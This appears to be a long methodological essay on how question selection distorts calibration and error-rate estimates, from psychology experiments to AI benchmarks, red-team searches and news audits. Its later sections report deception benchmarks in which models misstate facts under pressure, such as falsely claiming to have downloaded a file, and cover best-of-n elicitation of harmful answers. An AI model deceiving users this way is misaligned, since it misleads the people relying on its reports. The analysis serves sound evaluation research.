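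A better test would sample two sets of questions at random, one harder than the other. Overconfidence should be absent from both sets if selection causes it, but should appear in the hard set if difficulty causes it. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) describes two attempts at such a test, both made years earlier. In the first, 56 German students compared randomly drawn pairs of German cities and of American cities. Hoffrage expected the American pairs to be much harder, but accuracy was 75.7% for German cities and 76.0% for American ones. A colleague suggested that the students did well on the American pairs because they had never heard of many of the cities, and a city they hadn't heard of was probably small.

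The attempt failed as a test of difficulty because the two sets of questions were equally hard, but its results still cast some doubt on the claim that random sampling removes bias. The students were overconfident by 3.8 points on the German cities and underconfident by 3.7 points on the American ones. Neither figure is large, but they differ by 7.5 points even though both sets were sampled at random.

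The second attempt did separate difficulty from sampling. One hundred students in Salzburg compared pairs from a list of 286 famous people and said either who was born earlier or who lived longer. They got 73.5% of the birth questions right and 57.1% of the lifespan questions. Their average confidence was 76.8% on the birth questions and 62.3% on the lifespan questions, so they were overconfident by 3.3 points on the easier set and 5.2 on the harder one. Overconfidence differed by only 2 points between sets whose accuracy differed by 16, so the effect of difficulty was far too small to explain the gap of nearly 15 points in the first German experiment.

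Juslin and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the literature. They collected results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 who had answered representative ones. They counted a set of questions as representative only if its authors said they had defined a population of questions and sampled from it at random. Average confidence was 73% in both cases. Accuracy was 64% on selected questions and 72% on representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on selected questions and 1 point on representative ones, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The typical size of the bias on representative questions, ignoring its direction, was 3 points, so the near-zero average wasn't just the result of large errors canceling out.

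They then compared only hard sets, matching selected and representative ones on accuracy. With accuracy at 65% in both groups, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on representative ones. Selection therefore made a difference that difficulty couldn't explain. But hard questions still produced some overconfidence after random sampling, as Griffin and Tversky had said. The comparison is limited because it included only 12 representative sets and the original studies differed in many other ways. Nearly half of the full collection of representative sets also came from Juslin's own laboratory, which was a party to the dispute.

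### How random error produces a hard-easy effect

Even the remaining link with difficulty may not reflect a flaw in people's reasoning. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued that random error in stated confidence can look like bias. Suppose someone privately gives 100 answers a 70% chance of being right and another 100 a 90% chance, and these judgments are well calibrated. In each group, however, the person misreports 20 answers at the other figure. The answers reported at 90% then include 80 with a 90% chance of being right and 20 with a 70% chance, so 86% of them are right. Likewise, 74% of the answers reported at 70% are right. The person looks overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 70%, although confidence and accuracy both average 80%. This is regression to the mean, caused here by random error in the stated confidence.

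Because the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%, this error produces a hard-easy effect. Any error by someone who is purely guessing raises their stated confidence above 50%, and any error by someone who is certain lowers it below 100%. Very hard question sets therefore produce overconfidence, and very easy ones produce underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated from their own data that the error has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. That much error alone would create about 6 points of overconfidence when people got half the answers right, and about 6 points of underconfidence when they got them all right.

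Luck in the scores can produce the effect too, because accuracy both measures difficulty and enters the calculation of overconfidence. Merkle worked out how general the problem is. Let A be accuracy on a set of questions and C mean confidence on it. A hard-easy effect means that overconfidence, C − A, tends to be high when A is low, so that their covariance is negative:

Cov(A, C − A) = Cov(A, C) − Var(A) = SD(A) × [r × SD(C) − SD(A)]

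Here SD is the standard deviation across sets and r is the correlation between A and C. The covariance is negative whenever r × SD(C) is smaller than SD(A). Since r can't exceed 1, this is always true when confidence varies less from set to set than accuracy does. Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect, because luck makes accuracy vary more than confidence. A student who rushes through the experiment and states confidence at random has an r of zero, and so will also show it. In Merkle's model, realistic judges avoid the effect only on tests where they are almost certain about nearly every question.

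Merkle concluded that we can't tell how good a judge is from the presence of a hard-easy effect. The size of the effect can still be informative. A perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect only by luck, which averages out as tests get longer, so a large effect on long tests needs another explanation.

An analyst can remove this artifact by splitting each set's questions into halves and measuring accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that an unlucky score on the first half can't affect the second. Juslin and colleagues did this with the 17 representative sets from their laboratory and also corrected for errors at the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterward it rose by 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimated that people who got half the questions right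 would be overconfident by about 3 points. They advised caution because each correction relies on assumptions and any mistakes could add up.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model scored on several benchmarks, and so does the remedy of splitting each one. But luck in the scores can't explain the hard-easy effect on LifeEval, because Michael and colleagues took the chances of success from life tables. Models there went from overconfidence on the hardest version to underconfidence on the easiest. Errors at the ends of the confidence scale might still have contributed.

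### Interval estimates

The evidence for near-zero bias comes from questions with two possible answers. Researchers can also ask for a range, such as one the person is 90% sure contains a city's population. Usually, far fewer than 90% of these ranges contain the true value. Juslin and colleagues report that overconfidence is considerably greater in this format than in others.

Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to random error, which affects the two formats differently. When people choose between two answers, an error can push stated confidence too high or too low, and over many questions the errors partly cancel. An error that shifts a range in either direction makes it less likely to contain the truth. Suppose someone's knowledge of a quantity follows a normal distribution. A range that extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean then has a 90% chance of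 being right, but if the person places it one standard deviation too high or too low, the chance falls to about 74%. Juslin and colleagues also found a modest real bias specific to ranges, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it.

Even with a perfectly representative set of questions, measured overconfidence could therefore depend on how the researcher asks for confidence. If an audit found that a language model's stated percentages were well calibrated, that wouldn't show that its 90% ranges contained the right answer 90% of the time.

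### Which population should the sample represent?

The idea behind the German city experiments came from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley in the 1940s. He thought psychologists had a double standard because they took care to sample people but not the situations in which they tested them. To study how people judge size, he interrupted a student at random moments in her daily life and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. He called this approach representative design. It requires experimenters to draw test situations from the environment to which their conclusions will apply.

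That environment, or reference class, can be hard to define. Kahneman and Tversky objected that it is far from clear what would count as a representative set of questions about geography, politics or baseball. Even for cities, where a list exists, someone has to decide how small a city to include.

In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig show how much that decision can matter. Austrian students compared randomly drawn pairs of American cities. One group's pairs were drawn from all cities with more than 200,000 people, and the other's from only those with more than 400,000. The first group was right 72.3% of the time with an average confidence of 70.7%, so it was slightly underconfident. The second was right only 61.5% of the time with an average confidence of 73.6%, so it was overconfident by 12.1 points. That is almost as much overconfidence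 as Gigerenzer and colleagues had found with selected questions, even though both samples here were random.

Each of these groups had only ten students. Another 40 students compared pairs that the experimenters had put together based on which cities each student recognized, and the results were similar. Overconfidence was between −2.0 and 0.3 points with the longer list of cities and between 9.4 and 9.9 points with the shorter list.

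Clues that work well across a wide range of cities can fail among the largest ones. The students tended to choose a city they had heard of over one they hadn't. Always doing so would have been right 77.4% of the time on the longer list but only 69.3% on the shorter one. In Germany, the city with an intercity railway station was the larger one in 77% of the relevant pairs when the list included every city above 100,000 people, but in none when it included only those above 300,000. Yet the students were more confident about the largest cities, perhaps because more of the names were familiar.

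Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they don't know how to identify the right reference class. Any sample that represents one class will misrepresent a wider or narrower one. For example, a random draw from the 83 largest German cities is biased as a sample of the 500 largest or the 10 largest. They suggest using small, complete classes, such as all African countries, or finding out how often people come across different items in daily life. Following Brunswik, a researcher could also let the participants' own activities determine the sample.

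A chatbot's developer can come close to that last option, because the chatbot's logs record the questions people actually asked. Someone still has to choose which product, period and kinds of question to include. As with the two lists of American cities, the same model could look well calibrated on a random sample from one set of logs and overconfident on one from another.

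## Benchmarks whose questions were kept because models failed them

Many benchmark authors write or collect questions, try them on one or more models, and keep the ones the models get wrong. Researchers call a model used this way a model in the loop. Benchmark authors seldom draw questions at random from a source like a chatbot's logs.

One reason to keep questions that models failed is to create headroom, the distance between the best current score and a perfect one. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA in 2024 because models had become too good at older tests such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The company Artificial Analysis made a similar change to its overall index of model ability. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it dropped three tests from version 4.0, including one of general knowledge and one of competition mathematics,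 and added new ones such as AA-Omniscience.

Telling models apart also takes fewer questions when the questions are hard. Suppose 90% of users' questions are easy enough that two models always get them right, and the models score 60% and 70% on the other 10%. On 1,000 random users' questions, they would score about 96% and 97%, a gap barely larger than its standard error of 0.8 points. On 1,000 of the hard questions, the gap would be 10 points, with a standard error of 2.1. But the error rates on the hard questions would be 40% and 30%, ten times the rates on all users' questions.

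### Four filtering rules

TruthfulQA (2021) used one model, GPT-3-175B, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to filter some of its questions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested each one on the model several times. They dropped the questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's errors to write another 380 questions, which they did not test.

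SimpleQA's question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models to each question and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, Wei and colleagues took one of the four answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 instead, to make the questions slightly easier. A refusal didn't count as a wrong answer, so the rule favored questions that models answered incorrectly over questions where they admitted they didn't know.

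In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to remove errors and repetition. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they removed 73 questions that leading models had all got right.

FACTS Parametric, a test of factual recall, has the strictest rule for keeping questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built it from questions of interest to many users, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Popular topics made for easy questions, so they chose the least frequent topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to a search engine, supplied provisional answers. Five open-weight models then answered from memory, and they kept a question only if none of the five models matched the provisional answer. Human annotators checked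 the remaining questions, and 2,104 went into the benchmark.

Some of these rules favor hard questions much more strongly than others. The table compares an easy question, which each model has a 30% chance of getting wrong, with a hard one, for which the chance is 80%. It assumes the models' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance that the easy question passes | Chance that the hard question passes | Ratio |
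|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four answers wrong (SimpleQA) | 76% | 99.8% | 1.3 |
| All three models wrong (preferred in SimpleQA Verified) | 2.7% | 51% | 19 |
| All five models wrong (FACTS Parametric) | 0.24% | 33% | 135 |

A recent example is the 827-question Arabic benchmark that Alansari and Luqman (2026) describe in *HalluScore*. They kept the questions most likely to make several models hallucinate, then added others they hadn't tried on any model, partly to avoid biasing the evaluation.

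### The effect on error rates

TruthfulQA allows a direct comparison because Lin and colleagues reported scores for the untested questions separately. The truth score below is the average probability people gave that an answer was true. The scores for the filtered questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Untested questions | Filtered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
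| GPT-3-175B (in the loop) | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.209 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.287 | 0.238 | 0.261 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.298 | 0.289 | 0.293 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.386 |

GPT-3-175B scored about half as well on the filtered questions as on the untested ones. GPT-2 and UnifiedQA scored about the same on both sets, so GPT-3's drop probably comes from the filter rather than a difference in subject matter. GPT-J, which was trained more like GPT-3, scored 5 points lower on the filtered questions. In OpenTWBench, by contrast, filtering against a pool of models lowered an outside model's score almost as much as the scores of models in the pool. Filtering against a single model seems to select questions that trigger that model's particular mistakes, and filtering against a pool seems to select questions that are hard for models in general.

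Even the score of 0.284 doesn't apply to ordinary use, since Lin and colleagues wrote the untested questions to provoke false answers too.

Haas and colleagues reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each step of their work on SimpleQA. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
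| Keep one question per source page* | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates* | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer* | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of answers for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right* | 1,000 | 55.6 |

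The asterisks mark the steps that favored questions models had missed. In the early steps, this preference mainly decided which of several similar questions to keep, and the score hardly changed. The last step removed only 73 questions but lowered the score by 2.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy, and by that estimate it would have got about 71 of those 73 right. Haas and colleagues didn't name it among the three models used for filtering, but it evidently found the same questions easy.

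Haas and colleagues took the last step to restore the test's headroom, because cleaning had made it easier. The final score is therefore close to the original 55.1 partly by design. Comparing only those two numbers misses the increase of more than 4 points that came from correcting the faults in SimpleQA.

Filtering may account for some of those faults. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that selects for failures keeps the question. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a filter keeps all of them but only a fifth of the other 970. The share of faulty questions then rises from 3% to 13%. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. After several rounds of favoring questions that three models had missed, Haas and colleagues had to discard 145 of 1,218, or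 12%, as ambiguous or inconsistent with other sources. They may have applied a stricter standard, but filtering would also have raised the figure. Cheng and colleagues had humans check the questions after filtering, which is safer than checking them before.

On FACTS Parametric, the accuracy of 15 commercial models in 2025 ranged from 15.7% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall of 23.6% is almost certainly too high to use as an error rate for ordinary factual questions. Although the questions began with what users want to know, the authors selected for rare topics and then for failure by five models. To estimate the error rate on ordinary questions, an auditor would need to know what share of them passed each filter and how the models do on the rest.

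These scores also apply only to models answering from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models did almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they could use tools such as search. Such a benchmark would greatly overstate the error rate of a chatbot that looks things up, even if nobody had filtered the questions.

### The effect on rankings

Keeping questions because models failed them can distort a benchmark's ranking of models as well as inflate their error rates, depending on which models were used to choose the questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 450 that both get right and another 150 that the other model misses. If the benchmark keeps only the 400 questions that A missed, B scores 37.5% and A scores zero, although the two are equally good. Retesting A would raise its score only to the extent that its errors were due to chance.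 The bias against A is largest when the two models fail on different questions, and it disappears if they fail on the same ones.

Some TruthfulQA questions were filtered to favor ones GPT-3 got wrong, and the rest were not tested on it. GPT-3-175B and GPT-J scored almost the same on the untested questions, at 0.284 and 0.287. On the full benchmark, GPT-J led by 5 points, almost entirely because of the filtered questions.

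The filter also affected the benchmark's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. On all the questions, the truth scores of four GPT-3 models fell steadily with size, from 0.330 for the smallest to 0.236 for the second largest and 0.209 for the largest. On the untested questions, the second largest scored 0.258 and the largest 0.284, so the decline reversed at the last step. But most of the trend remained, because the smallest model scored 0.378. Lin and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-J's model family, which they hadn't used for filtering.

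The trend depends on the kind of question. Lin and colleagues turned their questions into simple trivia by changing one to three words in each. GPT-3 gave the wrong origin for fortune cookies (China) but the right one for chocolate chip cookies (the United States). In every model family, larger models answered the altered questions more truthfully than smaller ones. An evaluator could therefore nearly reverse the ranking of the same models by choosing whether to ask about popular misconceptions.

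Wei and colleagues worried that SimpleQA might be hard only for the OpenAI models they had used to build it, so they also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. They concluded that the benchmark was probably hard for leading models in general. That seems right, but Claude's low score doesn't show that the filter affected both companies' models equally. If the filter put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, GPT-4o's lead in accuracy would be larger on unfiltered questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on "correct given attempted", by 44.5% to 38.0%, and the filter could account for some of that lead.

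SimpleQA Verified provides better evidence, because Haas and colleagues scored 13 models on both the old and the new questions. The average hardly changed, falling by 0.3 points. Only four models changed by a statistically significant amount:

| Model | F1 on SimpleQA | F1 on SimpleQA Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (in the loop) | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
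| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |

GPT-4o was one of the three models whose failures Haas and colleagues looked for, and the two Claude models are successors to another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than OpenAI's o4-mini on the old questions and lower on the new ones. Filtering would produce this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and corrected reference answers, and either change could have moved the scores. Also, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third model, fell by only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

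Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in FACTS Parametric by filtering questions with five open-weight models and ranking commercial ones. This sensible precaution should make comparisons among the commercial models fairer, but not entirely fair, because the filtering would still lower a commercial model's score more if it happened to fail the same questions as those five. The filtering also makes the benchmark a poor way to compare commercial models with open-weight ones, especially the five used as filters.

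They took less care with FACTS Search, a companion test of how well models use a search engine. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and from one group of questions they also removed those that Gemini could answer with a search. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60.0%, though it came ninth on FACTS Parametric. It may be worse at searching, but the filter would have lowered its rank anyway.

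### Writers with and without a model in the loop

Unlike the comparisons above, the one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) was an experiment, with writers randomly assigned to three groups. The writers saw a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked each answer in the text. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Every writer received 75 cents for five questions, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages.

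For each passage where at least one question had fooled the model, Kaushik and colleagues assembled three equally sized sets of questions: those that had fooled the model, a random sample of all the questions by writers trying to fool it, and a random sample of questions by writers who worked without a model. They then tested models trained on a separate set of questions. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the marked text.

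| Model in the loop | Model tested | Written without a model | Written to fool the model | Fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 32.5 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 44.8 | 40.2 | 0.0 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 63.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 64.5 | 59.1 | 49.2 |

Writers who were trying to fool a model lowered its scores by only 3 to 7 points. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered scores by a further 10 to 40 points. Most of the distortion therefore came from discarding the failed attempts, and a benchmark that encouraged hard questions but kept all of them would avoid most of it.

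The last two rows also show the gap widening between BERT and RoBERTa, neither of which was in the loop. They were nearly level on ordinary questions, but RoBERTa was 26 points ahead on questions that had fooled ELECTRA. RoBERTa may have shared fewer of ELECTRA's mistakes than BERT did, rather than being the stronger model. It correctly answered only 7.3% of the questions that had fooled BERT, so it wasn't good at hard questions in general.

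The writers also changed what they asked about when they were trying to fool BERT. In samples of 1,130 questions from each set, 148 of the questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and that writers learned to avoid them. An auditor could correct this shift by reweighting the types of question, but the questions within each type would still have been selected because the model failed them.

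The experiment is a strong test of the effect of putting a model in the loop, but the exact numbers may not carry over to today's chatbots, because the models were much smaller and had to find answers in a passage instead of recalling them. Even the ordinary questions came from passages on which the model in the loop had failed at least once, which may partly explain why ELECTRA did worse on them than the others.

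### The effect on calibration

When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each SimpleQA answer as a percentage, accuracy was well below stated confidence. Keeping questions because models failed them probably exaggerated this gap, since selecting for wrong answers makes any model look more overconfident. Testing a new model doesn't remove the bias if that model gives the same wrong answers with the same confidence.

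However, the filter probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same filtered questions. If the filter had greatly lowered the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, then on ordinary questions the model would have to be right far more often than its answer frequencies implied. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the percentages it stated really were too high.

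Models are also overconfident on questions that nobody selected for failure. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, without filtering the questions by models' answers. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The expected calibration error was 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the instruction-trained versions. Both models in each pair answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't by itself explain the difference.

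The problem is much worse when question writers select directly for confident errors. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) is a calibration benchmark of 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues that get easier. Players can interrupt at any point, so a good player waits until they are confident enough. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They were told to keep the guess wrong until the second-last sentence or later, and clues that drew confident wrong guesses were welcome. This makes the selection ratio rise with confidence, so no single correction can fix the calibration curve.

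Sung and colleagues then held competitions between 17 human teams and three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct, and found that people were generally better calibrated. The design favored that result. Writers looked for clues that would mislead a model, while editors made sure that the clues were clear to people. GPT-3.5 didn't compete, which removes the bias from questions it missed by chance, but other models may well share its misconceptions. Sung and colleagues had also used older questions, which weren't written to fool models, to set the confidence at which each model would interrupt. A threshold that works on those questions will make a model interrupt too early on ones designed to make it confidently wrong.

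Their scoring method adds to the effect. For each clue, let g be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let c be its confidence, and let h be the share of the human teams' attempts so far that were right. The calibration error on a question, called CalScore, is

CalScore = 1 − r(mean of (1 − h) × g × c)

where r rescales the mean to run from 0 to 1. The factor 1 − h gives most weight to the early clues, before people know the answer. Sung and colleagues chose this weighting because a confident falsehood is more likely to mislead someone who doesn't know better, which is a reasonable concern. But the early clues are also the ones on which writers had worked to keep a model wrong. For a fair comparison between people and models, writers would have to look just as hard for clues that mislead people, or not look for misleading clues at all.

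### A hallucination rate that leaves out right answers

An analyst can also select by outcome after a model has answered every question. AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. If W is the share of all questions that it gets wrong and D the share that it declines to answer, then

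hallucination rate = W / (W + D)

A model's hallucination rate is a useful measure of how often it bluffs, but it is easy to mistake for the share of its answers that are false. The rate is the number of questions the model gets wrong divided by the number it either gets wrong or declines to answer. In results that Artificial Analysis published for Claude Fable 5.1, the model got 67% of questions right and had a net score of 43, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. This gives a hallucination rate of about 73%, although roughly three-quarters of the answers it gave were right.

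The rate is also based on different questions for each model. In the newest results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, so its hallucination rate depends only on the 21% of questions that it did not answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is, as its name suggests, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers, so its rate would cover most of the benchmark, including many questions that Fable 5.2 gets right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

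Learning more can raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 40% (20 of the 50 it didn't get right). An improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined and otherwise behaves the same. It gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 67%, though it makes the same false statements. The share of all questions answered wrongly stays at 20%, and the net score rises from 30 to 50.

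This can affect rankings, because version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index includes the hallucination rate. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, makes up 5%. If both enter the index as plain percentages, the improved model would gain 2 points for its accuracy and lose 1.3 for its hallucination rate.

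## Red-team searches and audits that start from known falsehoods

Even when a benchmark author discards easy questions, every model answers the same fixed list. A red-teamer keeps changing the prompts, often until the model fails. One failure proves that a behavior is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Any rate calculated from such a search depends on which situations the red-teamer tried, how many attempts they made and when they stopped.

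### The best of n attempts

Suppose a model answers a question falsely 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false answer in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question falsely on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one false answer is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99.99% in 1,000. An evaluator who asks each question 100 times and counts it as failed if any answer is false will therefore report a failure rate of about 63%, even though 99% of the model's answers are true.

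Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect on harmful answers. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email, to five models trained to refuse them. They took one answer to each request with the randomness in the model's word choice switched off, then 10,000 with it switched on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
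|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied after one attempt but were 10 points apart after 10,000, so the number of attempts can affect rankings as well as rates.

Knowing the number of attempts isn't enough to recover the ordinary failure rate. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every question, while another always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. Both fail on 1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts per question, the first has failed at least once on 63% of questions and the second on 1%.

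Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 attempts at each question it will have flagged at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if the model never fails. Angell and colleagues used an automated grader, so false alarms may account for part of the last column.

Stopping at the first failure also biases the estimate. Suppose many red-teamers each stop at their first failure, on attempt K, and report a failure rate of 1/K. If the true rate is 1%, their reports will average 4.7%, because those who fail early by luck report very high rates. A red-teamer can avoid this bias by continuing to a fixed number of failures r, at least two, and reporting (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is now the total number of attempts. This estimate is right on average, but only if every attempt has the same chance of failure.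 When a red-teamer learns from each reply, that chance changes between attempts, so there is no single rate to estimate.

### Deception rates under pressure

Some evaluators write scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive, then run each one a fixed number of times. Fixing the number of runs removes the stopping-rule problem, but the measured rate of deception still depends on the scenarios. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes that dependence measurable by using two versions of every scenario, with 1,532 pairs across 28 professional fields. The neutral version sets a routine task, and the induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed or a conflict between goals, while keeping the facts, tools and materials the same. The model counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts it has been given, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file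 after a tool reported that the file didn't exist. Another model, Claude Fable 5, graded the responses and agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97 of 100 cases.

Across nine models, the average deception rate rose from 10% to 51% on tasks that involved using tools, from 10% to 37% on coding and from 31% to 87% on long-running work. The average increase was 41.6 percentage points. Rankings changed too, as these results for long-running work show:

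| Model | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Of the nine models, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate and the highest induced rate. Claude Opus 5 had the highest neutral rate and the third-lowest induced rate. Which of the two would deceive less in practice depends on the share s of real tasks that resemble the induced versions. The overall rate is (1 − s) × neutral rate + s × induced rate. By this formula, Claude Opus 5 would deceive less than Grok 4.5 only if s were above 77%.

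Even the neutral rates don't estimate how often models deceive in ordinary work. Xu and colleagues deliberately made tools fail in some tasks, which gave the models a failure to hide. If only one real task in 20 offered such an opportunity to deceive, a 10% neutral rate would correspond to deception on 0.5% of tasks.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering benchmark, shows the problem more clearly. Seven models had deception rates of 49.88% and 64.29% on its two kinds of neutral scenario. "Neutral" means only that the prompt contains no reward or pressure. In the first kind, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. In the second, the user openly asks for help deceiving someone. Liu and colleagues had a model draft several variants of each scenario, then picked the most natural and relevant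 ones by hand. The rates describe how models handle impossible or dishonest requests, and nobody knows what share of real requests are like that.

Comparing two versions of a scenario is a sound way to measure the effect of an inducement on that scenario. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly measured how 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behavior. They explicitly guarded against circular analysis, in which a researcher picks out an effect because it looks large in some data and then measures it on the same data. That would exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that a filtered question looks harder on the answers used to filter it. But even a carefully measured effect depends on the scenarios. In DecepEval, for example, the average increase was 28 points on coding and 56 on long-running work.

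Stronger inducements don't always produce more deception. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 600 tool-use tasks, starting with an incentive alone and adding the other three inducements one at a time. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model often warned about safety, so the heavier prompts may have made the manipulation obvious. An evaluator who tested only the prompts with all four inducements would have missed the much higher deception rate with the incentive alone.

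### News audits that start from false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a catalog of provably false claims spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's audits give each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each of 10 claims sampled from this catalog. One prompt is a neutral question, one assumes the claim is true, and one comes from a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation. For the latest edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in May. In the January edition, it reported that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

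This rule selects claims because they are false and spreading, whether or not any chatbot got them wrong. That makes it closer to selection by topic than to outcome-dependent selection, so reweighting can correct part of the bias. Suppose chatbots repeat false claims in response to 10% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 50% of malicious ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 28%. If 90% of real questions about these claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, reweighting to match would lower the rate to about 12%. That rate would still apply only to questions about known falsehoods, which may be a tiny share of what people ask.

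Because every claim is false, the audit also can't detect when a chatbot is too skeptical. A chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, though it would be useless for checking the news.

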